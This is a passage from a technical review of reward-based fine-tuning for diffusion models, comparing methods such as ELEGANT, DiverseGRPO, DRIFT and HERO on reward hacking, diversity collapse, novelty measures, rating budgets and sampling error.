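3. The main network learns the correction $u$ from these new starts by backpropagation through the denoising steps.

The last stage needs a differentiable reward model, so people cannot supply the ratings directly.

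The clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from a test on short DNA sequences whose true rewards were known from laboratory measurements. Uehara and colleagues trained a reward model on half the data and compared its scores with the measured values.

| Method | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

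ELEGANT lost 0.011 in the reward model's score but gained 0.12 in true reward. Without the penalty, the generator produced the same sequence every time, so it showed both reward hacking and diversity collapse. Updating only some of the denoising steps did not help; two versions that did so had true rewards of 0.77 and 0.78.

The penalty preserved only part of the variety. Pairs of eight-letter sequences from the pretrained model differed by 5.3 edits on average, compared with 2.5 for ELEGANT in a run with half the penalty weight.

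For images, the same researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor and 12,800 reward queries. ELEGANT's average score was 8.62, about 2% below the 8.80 reached without the penalty, and the confidence intervals overlap. The version without the penalty also lacked the learned initial noise, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. That version's images became meaningless once the score reached about 7, so further gains in score did not reflect better images.

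The image results include no direct measure of variety. They give KL divergences of 0.34 for ELEGANT and 6.03 without the penalty, but these figures cannot be on the formula's scale. The paper gives 6.00 as the cutoff for the top 5% of aesthetic scores. If that cutoff applies to the original model's images, a true divergence of 0.34 would allow at most 31% of the new images to score above 6.00, far too few for an average of 8.62. The figures show that ELEGANT stayed closer to the original model, but not how much variety it kept.

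*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) later treated the method more rigorously and extended it to other divergences. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (2026) still starts from the same objective.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for rare kinds

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes count for more. The trained model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 would have shares of 57% and 43%. An image generator cannot compute these probabilities, but a method can estimate them by counting how often each kind of image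 appears in a group of samples.

DiverseGRPO does something similar. It measures how different the images for one prompt look using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity, and sorts them into clusters. An image in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ images receives the total reward

$$R_i = Q_i + 0.7\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}},$$

where $Q_i$ is the reward model's score. For the kinds with rewards 0.8 and 0.6, the totals are equal when the shares are about 60% and 40%. A KL penalty with $\alpha=0.5$ gives the same mixture, but the bonus works without a reference model.

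The bonus also applies to rare failures. If a group of 24 images contained one smeared image in its own cluster and the other 23 in a second cluster, the smeared image would receive a bonus 2.7 higher than each of the others. The PickScores in the results are all near 0.88, so the larger bonus would outweigh any difference in quality unless the program rescales the bonus or the PickScores.

The second part of DiverseGRPO changes the penalty, which is usually weakest at the early, noisy steps, which largely determine the composition. DiverseGRPO omits the division by the noise variance and applies the penalty only to the first four denoising steps (out of ten for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium).

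| Model and training reward | Variety, Flow-GRPO | Variety, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPS v3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

(Variety here is the DreamSim measure.)

DiverseGRPO raised variety by 14% to 19% over Flow-GRPO without lowering reward. However, Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty because the penalty slows the improvement in quality, so the table does not show whether DiverseGRPO works better than an ordinary penalty. The variety figures come from DreamSim, which DiverseGRPO also used to form clusters in training. This favours DiverseGRPO, although it led on the other variety measures too.

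In a case similar to the lighthouse one, a single image at training step 720 showed an elephant from the side. It was the only side view, so it received a large bonus, and the generator continued to make side views later in training.

### DRIFT: three changes to training

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* takes its name from the limiting case of collapse, in which all probability lies on one image. Its method, DRIFT, is meant to reduce collapse rather than eliminate it, and changes training in three ways.

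The method generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt, then trains on a tightly grouped half. To choose that half, it finds the image with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours and keeps that image and those neighbours. This removes outliers whose extreme rewards would shift the generator sharply.

It also adds random noise to the prompt's vectors during training, with more noise at the early steps. At equal reward, this raised variety by 3% to 15%, depending on the measure. Adding the noise only after training made no noticeable difference.

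The third change is a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group. DRIFT caps the bonus because strange or poor images can look very different and would otherwise receive too large a bonus. It calculates separate advantages for reward and variety before adding them, so that a change in the scale of one does not make the other negligible.

Liu, Li and colleagues state a theorem that this bonus does not change which generator is best. The bonus is the sum of the changes in variety between steps, and such a sum leaves the best generator unchanged only if its total is the same for every rollout. Here the total equals the variety of the finished image, so the bonus does change which generator is best. If it did not, a generator that always makes the same image could still be the best under average reward.

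The table shows results with PickScore as the training reward. According to the paper, the table compares the methods' variety at equal reward and their reward at equal variety, so each method's two figures do not come from the same trained model.

| Method | SD 1.5, variety at equal reward | SD 1.5, reward at equal variety | SD 3.5, variety at equal reward | SD 3.5, reward at equal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
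| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 0.741 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.618 | 0.444 | 0.854 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 0.913 |

Before training, variety was 0.748 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.647 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. At equal reward, DRIFT kept 76% of that variety on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 73% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while plain GRPO kept 51% and 58%. The ordinary KL penalty helped little. DreamSim, one of the four variety measures, is also used in DRIFT's training. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's average lead over the other trained methods was 36% on DreamSim and between 9% and 25% on the three measures it had not trained on.

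DRIFT did not lose reward at equal variety, but the table does not show how high its reward could rise if variety did not matter. Giving the variety bonus too much weight slowed improvement in the main reward. DRIFT also has to generate and compare extra images.

DRIFT trains on images with similar rewards, which conflicts with the experiments in which training on the greatest reward spread worked best. In DRIFT's own test, the half with similar rewards gave 9% to 31% more variety at equal reward than a half with large reward differences. One possible explanation is that large differences speed up both learning and collapse. The ExploreNet test measured only how well images matched their prompts, so it would not have detected a loss of variety.

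### Preferences that no single score can represent

All the remedies so far assume that each image has a reward. *Towards General Preference Alignment* starts from preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three users rank three styles, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

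The paper replaces the reward with a game between two generators. Each makes an image, and the one whose image is preferred wins. In a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can win more often by changing what it makes. For the three styles, this means both generators make each style a third of the time. A generator that made only A would lose two thirds of its comparisons against one that made only C.

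The equilibrium keeps variety here because the preferences are cyclic. When one kind beats every other, even with just 51% of votes, an equilibrium without a penalty consists of that kind alone. The method therefore adds a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, and its generator after step $s$ is

$$p_{s+1}(x)\propto \exp\left(\frac{P(x\succ p_s)}{\eta}\right)p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\tau/\eta}\,p_s(x)^{1-\tau/\eta}.$$

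$P(x\succ p_s)$ is the probability that image $x$ is preferred to an image from the current generator. The last two factors serve the same purpose as SEIKO's two KL terms. If the process converges, its limit $p$ is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(P(x\succ p)/\tau)$, which is the earlier optimum with the reward replaced by a win rate.

Win rates also compress large differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an image with reward 0.8 beats one with reward 0.6 in 55% of comparisons. With $\tau=0.05$, the odds favoring the higher-reward image are 2.7 to 1, compared with 55 to 1 when $\alpha=0.05$ applies to the rewards themselves. A smaller $\tau$ would raise the odds, but no image's win rate can exceed 1, however much the reward model overrates it.

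The method, Diff.-NPO, trains on the best and worst of eight images for each prompt. It uses the DPO loss, with a mixture of the pretrained and previous models as the reference. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, its images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5% of comparisons, averaged over five scoring models, compared with 74.8% for online DPO. The ImageReward score was 0.890 with an equal mixture of the two reference models and 0.686 with the pretrained model alone.

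These experiments do not test the argument about cycles, because they choose the preferred images by average rank, which puts each batch in a single order with no cycles. A squared loss that follows the theory more closely did worse than the DPO-style loss, whose form comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The gain may come mainly from letting the reference model change during training. The same five scoring models supplied both the training labels and the final comparisons. The results include no measure of variety.

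### When less variety is acceptable

A user who wants one style gains little from variety. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, a generator held at $\alpha=0.5$ gives this user the kind of image they like less 40% of the time. If the ratings are accurate and the user's taste is stable, diversity collapse is the intended result of personalisation.

Even a single user may want variety when the scores are unreliable. Uehara and colleagues give the example of protein design, where researchers want diverse candidates for laboratory tests. If the candidates are nearly identical, a reward model that is wrong about one is probably wrong about all of them. Liu and colleagues argue that variety also matters in art, advertising and game design, where people use a generator to find ideas they did not already have.

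The case for preserving variety is strongest when many users share a model. Suppose half the users want only the first kind of image and half want only the second, and each request returns four images. The table shows the chance that a user sees at least one image of the kind they want.

| Mixture | Users who want the first kind | Users who want the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 94% | 94% |
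| 1.5 to 1 | 97% | 87% |
| 55 to 1 | Almost 100% | 7% |

At 55 to 1, the second group almost never gets what it wants. A user can sometimes solve this by asking for an aerial view in the prompt, if the trained model still follows such requests. This is harder when a preference is difficult to put into words. In DiverseGRPO's comparison, the Flow-GRPO baseline produced nearly identical expressions and viewpoints when prompted for a photo of a young woman.

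A provider can keep the shared model varied and narrow the output for each person, instead of choosing the same mixture for everyone. *Personalize at Test Time* narrows the output by steering a frozen generator. This works only if the shared model still makes the kinds of image that its users want.

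## Measuring reward, rating cost and variety

A shared model's reward score can rise even if the model stops making some kinds of image that its users want, or needs many ratings to improve, so variety and the number of ratings need to be measured separately. The examples below come from HERO and D3PO, which trained on human ratings in their main experiments, and from SEIKO and ExploreNet, which used scoring models.

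### Reward during and after training

A learning curve plots reward against the number of ratings used. It shows the reward at any smaller budget and the number of ratings needed to reach a given reward. Suppose one method's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7 within 500 ratings and stays there, while another method needs 5,000 ratings to reach 0.8. The second method has the higher final reward, but the first is better for someone who can rate only 500 images. The curves for ExploreNet and Flow-GRPO cross in this way.

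Yang and colleagues plot D3PO's reward against the number of image pairs generated, while Li and colleagues plot ExploreNet's against the number of network updates. Each of those updates corresponds to 768 rated images, so comparing the two plots requires converting their horizontal axes to the same unit.

A final score also depends on which saved version of the model the researchers report. Li and colleagues saved a version every 60 updates, 50 in total. If all 50 were equally good and each evaluation had independent random error, the highest score would be too high by about 2.2 standard deviations of that error. They avoided this bias by reporting the last version, from update 3,000, regardless of its score. ExploreNet's lead over Flow-GRPO on GenEval2 was 0.070 at that point and 0.072 averaged over the last five saved versions.

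### New prompts and compositional tests

Testing the generator on held-out prompts, which were not used in training, shows whether it has overfitted to the training prompts. But this is a poor test for reward hacking in the ExploreNet experiments, because the same vision-language model scored the images for both sets of prompts. A generator that had learned to exploit this model's mistakes could score well on both.

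Compositional tests measure whether an image contains what the prompt specifies. GenEval2 splits each prompt into separate questions. The scoring model assigns a probability $q_j$ to the acceptable answers to question $j$, and the image's score is the geometric mean over $m$ questions:

$$(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m)^{1/m}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.43, while the ordinary average would be 0.63, so one missing object lowers an image's score a lot. The older GenEval has 553 prompts written from templates, with four images for each. An object detector checks the images. Because the two tests use different scorers, a gain on both is better evidence than a gain on either alone.

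Neither test measures how attractive an image is. Flow-GRPO more than doubled the original model's GenEval2 score, but the average aesthetic score of its images went from 5.52 to 5.50. An overall average also doesn't show which skills improved. VVRBench-Fast is a layout test that a program scores without any learned model. On its prompts about which objects appear, ExploreNet scored 0.77 and Flow-GRPO 0.63. On counting, ExploreNet scored 0.66 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, a difference well within the variation between runs.

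### Human preference

Human choices are the most direct evidence of what people want, but a win rate depends on the question, the raters and the competing images. For example, Li and colleagues told annotators to judge the match with the prompt first and visual quality second, while Yang and colleagues asked only which image matched the text best.

Win rates also depend on how many options raters have. ExploreNet won 66.4% of its comparisons with Flow-GRPO, where chance would give 50%. D3PO won 55.7% of the votes on prompt alignment, but its raters chose among four images, so chance would give 25%. The original model received 14.7% of those votes. If the Bradley-Terry model extends to four options, D3PO would beat the original model in $55.7/(55.7+14.7)$, or 79%, of direct comparisons. ExploreNet beat its own original model in 68.1%. This difference doesn't show that D3PO is the better method,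 because the two studies started from different models and used different prompts.

### Why a second scoring model is not an independent check

Researchers often test for reward hacking with a scoring model that they did not use to rate images during training. This test works only if the model makes different errors from the one used in training.

Suppose each score is an image's true quality plus an error, and the errors of scorers A and B are normal, with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. If training raises A's score by $\Delta$ only by finding images that A overrates, B's score rises by about $\rho\Delta$. For example, if $\rho=0.6$, B's score rises by about 60% as much as A's, even though the images are no better.

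There are good reasons to expect such a correlation. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS all learned from people's choices among images. If those people tended to prefer saturated colours, all three models may have learned to reward saturation. Other models of general taste might also fail on the train-window prompt in the same way as PickScore. Scoring models can also share a network. The LAION predictor is a small model that takes CLIP's image features as input, and the CLIP score uses the same family of features, so both can score an image wrongly if CLIP represents it badly.

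Averaging many scorers helps less than one might expect. If each has error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ scorers has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

For five scorers with $\rho=0.6$, this is $0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ for five independent scorers. The five correlated scorers therefore reduce variance about as much as one and a half independent ones would.

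In one case in the D3PO study, three automatic scores agreed with one another but not with people. One of the study's baselines fine-tuned the generator on only the preferred images.

| Model | CLIP score | BLIP score | ImageReward | Share of human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.7 | 1.95 | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 31.0 | 1.97 | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| D3PO | 31.9 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 55.7% |

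The CLIP and BLIP scores measure how well an image matches its text. The fine-tuned baseline scored higher than the original on all three automatic measures but received fewer votes. The gap in votes is small and could be due to chance, or the baseline's images may have resembled D3PO's and lost votes to them. The difference between D3PO and the original was much larger, and the votes and scores ranked those two models in the same order.

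An object detector or a fixed program is a better second check than another preference model because it is likely to make different mistakes. But it covers only what it can detect, so people still need to judge overall quality.

### Two measures of variety

Both common measures of variety start from a network that turns each image into a list of features $f(x)$. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their features, which is 1 for identical images. The mean pairwise distance among $N$ images is

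$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(f(x_i),f(x_j))\big).$$

Hiranaka and colleagues use this formula with CLIP features. Uehara and colleagues apply the same idea to proteins, measuring distance by the number of edits between two sequences.

The Vendi score estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. It starts from an $N\times N$ table $K$ of all the similarities, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ of $K/N$ are never negative (for cosine similarity) and add up to 1, so they act like the shares of different kinds of image. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

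$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where terms with $\lambda_i=0$ count as zero.

Suppose a generator makes four lighthouse pictures, consisting of two identical shore views and two identical aerial views. If a shore view and an aerial view have similarity 0, then

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is $\log 2$ and the Vendi score is 2, matching the two kinds of picture. Of the six pairs, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean distance is 0.67. Other sets of four compare as follows, again with similarity 0 between different images.

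| Four images | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical and one different | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 4 |

Larger sets of images can have the same mean distance but very different Vendi scores. A set of 24 images made up of twelve copies each of two unrelated images has a mean distance of 0.52 and a Vendi score of 2. A set of 24 different images, each with a similarity of 0.48 to every other, has the same mean distance but a Vendi score of 9.6. Mean distance alone can therefore fail to reveal a collapse to two repeated images.

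Vendi scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same features and the same number of images. Real pictures for the same prompt rarely have similarity 0. If the shore and aerial views had similarity 0.8, the four-picture example would score 1.38 instead of 2, although a viewer would still see two compositions. The highest possible score is $N$, so a batch of 64 can score higher than a batch of 8 from the same generator.

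Measuring variety also requires several images for each prompt. Most of the ExploreNet evaluations used only one, so they cannot show whether repeated requests give the same picture. GenEval's four images per prompt would have allowed a rough measurement, but the paper doesn't report one. Its annotators did find that ExploreNet changed content and composition more than Flow-GRPO had, relative to the original model (86.1% of judgments, with ties split). However, this doesn't measure variety, because a generator that always made the same new picture could still differ greatly from the original.

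### Reading variety beside quality

A generator can score well on variety by making bad images, since random static and deformed objects also differ from one another. In SEIKO's molecule experiment, where a trained model supplied the scores, the guidance method had the highest variety (0.88) but a druglikeness of only 0.73. SEIKO's bootstrap version had slightly lower variety (0.83) and the best druglikeness (0.88). Uehara and colleagues report variety for proteins and molecules, but their image table contains only reward.

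Removing failures can also make variety appear to fall. Suppose that half of a generator's images succeed. Two successful images have an average distance of 0.1, while any pair that includes a failure has an average distance of 0.3. About a quarter of pairs contain two successes, so the mean distance is

$$0.25\times0.1+0.75\times0.3=0.25.$$

If training removes every failure and leaves the successful images as varied as before, the mean distance still falls to 0.1, so the generator appears to have lost 60% of its variety.

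The variety of HERO's images, measured with CLIP, tended to fall during training and ended slightly below that of the original model. Some of that fall may be a loss of useful variety, and some may come from making fewer bad images. Measuring the distance among successful images alone, and reporting the success rate with it, would separate the two. HERO also generated its test images from noise near that of liked images, so its variety score does not show how varied the trained model's images would be with ordinary noise.

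When a reward model supplies the scores, researchers can instead compare variety at the same reward, as the DRIFT experiments did. Plotting variety against reward throughout training allows that comparison at every reward level and shows how much variety falls with each further gain in reward.

### Rating budgets

The table counts the training ratings for one trained model and leaves out those used only for evaluation.

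| Experiment | Who or what rated | One rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, aesthetics | Scoring model | Score for one image | 15,360 |
| D3PO, hands | People | Normal or deformed | About 5,000 |
| D3PO, safety | One person, with a second checking | Safe or unsafe | About 10,000 |
| D3PO, prompt alignment | 16 people | Better of two images | 40,000 |
| D3PO, file size or aesthetics | Program or scoring model | Comparison based on scores | 32,000 images scored |
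| HERO, one of four prompts | One person | Good or bad | 512, plus 8 best-image picks |
| HERO, hands | One person | Good or bad | 1,152, plus 9 best-image picks |
| ExploreNet | Vision-language model | Score for one image | 2.3 million |

HERO's picks have to be converted into ordinary labels. If each pick counts as 20 labels, the upper estimate, HERO's 512 labels become equivalent to 672. Pairwise choices also need converting, because the 40,000 comparisons in D3PO's alignment experiment covered 80,000 images.

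HERO used 512 ratings, a thirtieth of SEIKO's 15,360. But HERO's ratings all concern one prompt, whereas SEIKO spread its ratings over 50 animal names, or about 307 for each, so HERO used more per prompt. Neither comparison shows which method is more efficient, since SEIKO could also learn about one animal from ratings of another.

An aesthetic score can also distinguish between two acceptable images that would both be labeled "good" in a good/bad rating. A scoring model gives the same image the same score every time, while people's judgments vary.

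The stopping points also differ. D3PO's 5,000 labels were collected over five rounds of training, but a shorter run might have done nearly as well. To compare how many ratings two methods need, researchers have to choose a target, such as 30% normal hands, and find the number of ratings after which each method's curve stays above it.

### Computing cost

The number of ratings and the amount of computation can change independently. In the ExploreNet experiments, generating 24 images for one prompt took 600 denoising steps at 25 steps per image and 240 at ten, but both settings need 24 ratings. ExploreNet used as many ratings as Flow-GRPO but took 25% longer per update. SEIKO can also use more computation per update without collecting more ratings.

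Whether the number of ratings or GPU time matters more depends on the rater. A scoring model can rate images easily, so GPU time is usually the limit. A human rater's time is expensive, and slow training can waste it. In HERO's hand task, labelling 128 images at half a second each takes 64 seconds, and the update that follows takes about 150 seconds. Over nine rounds, the rater would spend about ten minutes labelling and 22 minutes waiting, not counting image generation. A method with fewer labels but much slower updates could therefore take up more of the rater's time.

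Reporting the number of ratings, rater time and GPU hours separately lets readers apply their own prices. A single efficiency figure combines the three using weights that suit only one set of prices.

### Sampling error

Hiranaka and colleagues judged each HERO model on 64 images. If 48 succeed, the success rate is 75%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{64}}=0.054.$$

The 95% interval is $0.75\pm1.96\times0.054$, or roughly 64% to 86%. This accounts only for random variation in which 64 images the model generated. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 290 images.

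Using more images does not reduce the variation between training runs or evaluators. HERO's three black-cat runs had a standard deviation of 13 points. Sampling error with 64 images would account for about 5.4 points of that, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 12 points from runs and evaluators combined. Because each run had a different evaluator, differences between the models cannot be separated from differences in the evaluators' standards.

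The original model's success rates on the same prompt had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, although sampling alone would give about 6.2 and there were no training runs to add variation. Differences in strictness could explain the rest, but so could chance, as there are only three values.

With three runs, the standard error of HERO's average is $13/\sqrt3$, or 7.5 points. The usual 95% interval for three runs extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, which gives a range from 43% to the maximum of 100%. The formula is crude here because success rates cannot exceed 100%, but the average is still uncertain when three runs differ this much.

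The confidence intervals for ExploreNet's gains over Flow-GRPO depend on which sources of error they include. Li and colleagues resampled the 80 test prompts and found a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.11 for the GenEval2 gain, using the last five saved versions. That interval treats the six trained models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. An interval based on the variation between the three runs per method is about −0.01 to 0.15 for the gain at update 3,000. The same calculation for ImageReward gives 0.11 to 0.22. The ImageReward gain is therefore more certain than the GenEval2 gain, even though ExploreNet trained on GenEval2.

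### Specifying a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two online methods starts from the same pretrained model and the same prompts. It also needs the following:

1. Equal rating budgets, with the same kind of rater. If HERO gets 512 labels and eight best-image picks, its competitor should get up to 672 labels.
2. Several training runs per method, including the weaker ones in the average.
3. Raters who do not know which method made an image and who did not train any of the models. Each should judge images from every run, so that strictness does not favour one method.
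4. The same sampler at test time, with the same guidance scale, number of steps and distribution of initial noise.
5. Full learning curves for reward and variety, with evaluations at rating counts chosen in advance.

Li and colleagues met most of these requirements by using equal budgets, three runs, hidden labels and matching initial noise, but they did not measure variety. HERO's results still do not include a test in which the original and trained models start from the same kind of noise.

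A study that meets all five requirements need not be large. Suppose two methods each have seven training runs on one prompt, with the equivalent of 672 labels per run. Three raters then judge 64 images from each run at four points on the learning curve. That makes 9,408 training labels and 10,752 evaluation labels, or about 2.8 hours of work at half a second per label. If both methods varied as much between runs as HERO did on the black cat, their average success rates would have to differ by about 15 points to be distinguishable with 95% confidence.

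## Testing claims of novelty

Researchers use the word "novel" to claim that a method is new, that it makes new kinds of image, or that a new component causes its higher score. A fair comparison of two methods shows which scores higher, but it does not establish any of these claims. Each needs different evidence. To show that a method is new, researchers have to describe the closest earlier methods correctly. To show that it makes new kinds of image, they have to compare its images with a stated set of older ones. To show that a new component causes the higher score, they need an experiment that changes only that component.

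### New compared with which images?

An image can be new compared with the images that someone has rated, those that the pretrained model makes, or those in the training data, and it can be new by one comparison but not by another. For example, if the pretrained model often draws lighthouses from above but no rater has seen such a picture, an aerial view is new compared with the rated images but not with the model's usual output. If it also reproduces a photograph from the training data, it isn't new compared with that data either.

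Uehara and colleagues use "novel" to mean new to the raters. They call regions more novel where rated data are sparser, and SEIKO's uncertainty bonus is larger there. An aerial view therefore stops being novel once enough similar views have been rated. One could test this kind of novelty by recording how uncertain the reward model was about each round's samples before they were rated, and comparing SEIKO with its greedy version. The published tables don't include the data for this test because they describe only the finished models.

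Novelty during the search does not guarantee varied final outputs, as SEIKO's protein experiment illustrates. The task was to design fluorescent proteins, written as sequences of 237 letters, using 2,000 ratings from a trained scoring model. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Value (reward minus a tiny KL penalty) | Diversity |
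|---|---|---|
| SEIKO with bootstrap bonus | 3.87 | 2.2 |
| SEIKO with UCB bonus | 3.84 | 2.6 |
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 2.5 |
| PPO | 3.63 | 2.5 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 2.7 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 2.4 |

The bootstrap version had the highest reward and the lowest diversity. The UCB version had almost as high a reward and more diversity than most of the alternatives, so a high reward did not require low diversity. The table gives no margin of error for diversity, so some of the gap between 2.2 and 2.6 could be chance. Uehara and colleagues state that diversity was not their main aim. They included it because biologists usually report it, and their image table leaves it out.

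Under SEIKO's closed form, fine-tuning can only reweight what the pretrained model already makes, so a kind of image that seems new compared with that model's output is one that has become much more common. Showing that the pretrained model never made it takes many samples. If a kind is absent from 64 of the pretrained model's images, it could still make up as much as 4.6% of that model's output (the upper 95% limit). With 300 images, the limit falls to 1%.

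### Checking for copies

A nearest-neighbour check looks for the training image most similar to each generated one. With image features $f$, the distance from a generated image $x$ to the training set $D$ is

$$d(x)=\min_{y\in D}\big(1-\cos(f(x),f(y))\big).$$

A small distance between a generated image and its nearest training image suggests a copy, but the right threshold depends on the subject. If the training set has thousands of similar lighthouse photographs, almost any new lighthouse picture will be close to one of them. Real photographs that the model never trained on provide a baseline. If 1% of them lie within 0.05 of a training image and 6% of the generated images do, the generator is probably copying some of the time.

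The features used to compare images also limit the check's accuracy. A network that mainly encodes the subject can assign a small distance to two different photographs of the same lighthouse, and it can miss a copied logo in the corner of an otherwise new picture. People therefore need to look at the closest pairs, and comparing small patches helps find partial copies. The check also requires the training data, which many developers do not release.

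Online alignment adds no outside photographs to the training data, but it can make the model reproduce memorised pictures more often. Suppose 1% of the pretrained model's images for a prompt reproduce one memorised picture, whose reward is 0.2 higher than that of the other images. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal generator would produce that picture 6.9% of the time. The pretrained model's images also need to be checked for copies, because otherwise one can't tell whether alignment raised the rate.

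### Kernel-based novelty scores

The nearest neighbour is only one image, while a kernel-based score uses the whole reference set. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a function that gives the similarity of two images. One such score is

$$N(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x,$$

where $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each reference image, $K$ is the table of similarities among the reference images, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is high when the reference images together account for little of $x$.

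If features have length 1 and the reference set is one picture repeated $n$ times, the formula becomes $1-ns^2/(n+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the similarity between $x$ and that picture. With nine copies and $\lambda=1$, another identical picture scores 0.10, one with similarity 0.8 scores 0.42, and an unrelated one scores 1. SEIKO's UCB bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{N(x)}$ when the kernel is the dot product of two images' feature lists and the reference set is the rated images. In the earlier worked example, type A had nine ratings and a bonus of 0.316, which is $\sqrt{0.10}$.

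The novelty score depends on the choice of kernel. Suppose the reference set has nine shore views and nine aerial views, the similarity between the two kinds is 0, and a new picture's features are an equal blend of both. The picture's distance to the nearest reference image is 0.29, but the product kernel gives it a score of only 0.10, the same as an exact copy, because its features are a combination of those already in the reference set. A kernel whose similarity falls off quickly with distance would give the blend a higher score.

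Another kernel method compares two whole sets of images. It averages the products $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over each set to get the matrices $C_{\text{new}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$, then computes the eigenvalues of

$$C_{\text{new}}-\eta\,C_{\text{old}}.$$

A positive eigenvalue indicates a kind of image that is more than $\eta$ times as common in the new set. Suppose the original model makes 90% shore views and 10% aerial views, and the trained model makes 50% shore views, 30% aerial views and 20% close-ups of the lamp. If different kinds have similarity 0, the eigenvalues for $\eta=1$ are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so aerial views and close-ups count as new, while for $\eta=5$ only close-ups do.

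Like variety measures, these scores need a measure of quality beside them, because 20% static instead of 20% close-ups would give the same eigenvalues.

### Change from the original model's picture

ExploreNet's 86.1% result measures change between matched pictures. Li and colleagues showed three annotators a picture from the original model beside unlabelled pictures from Flow-GRPO and ExploreNet, and asked which of the two differed more from the original in content or composition. They told the annotators to ignore differences that were only in colour, lighting, texture or style. The annotators chose ExploreNet in 181 of 216 judgments and Flow-GRPO in 25, with 10 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 86.1%, with a 95% interval from 80.1% to 91.4%.

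All three annotators gave the same answer to this question in 70.8% of cases, compared with 47.7% when asked which picture they preferred. ExploreNet almost certainly changed these scenes more than Flow-GRPO did.

The result does not measure variety within a prompt or show that the pictures were new to the original model. All three pictures for a prompt came from the same initial noise. If that noise gave a shore view before training and an aerial view afterwards, annotators would see a large change, even if the original model often drew aerial views from other noise. A better test would generate 100 pictures per prompt from the original model, each from different noise, and measure the distance from ExploreNet's picture to the nearest one. The baseline would be the same distance for one more picture from the original model.

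Li and colleagues argue that the changes were improvements, since people also preferred ExploreNet's pictures. That is plausible, but the two averages do not establish it, because ExploreNet could have changed the scene most for some prompts and won on others. The annotators judged the same 72 sets of pictures in both tasks, so the data could be used to check whether ExploreNet won more often where it changed the scene more.

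### HERO's account of SEIKO

A narrow claim about a method is the easiest to check. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) includes the sentence "We are not the first to utilize human preference in diffusion models". Its method, MultiBO, shows the user several images each round, and the user picks those closest to the picture they have in mind. Bayesian optimisation, a relative of the bandit methods, then chooses how to transform the generator's internal features for the next round. The paper's novelty claim covers interactive personalisation without training, for cases where rewording the prompt has almost stopped helping, so a single earlier method with all these properties would refute it.

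HERO's claim is broader and depends on how Hiranaka and colleagues describe earlier methods. They group SEIKO with DDPO and DPOK as methods that require a predefined reward function or reward model, and write that SEIKO's reward functions come from "extensive feedback datasets". But SEIKO starts without any ratings and fits its reward model to the ones it collects in each round, much as HERO does with its embedding network.

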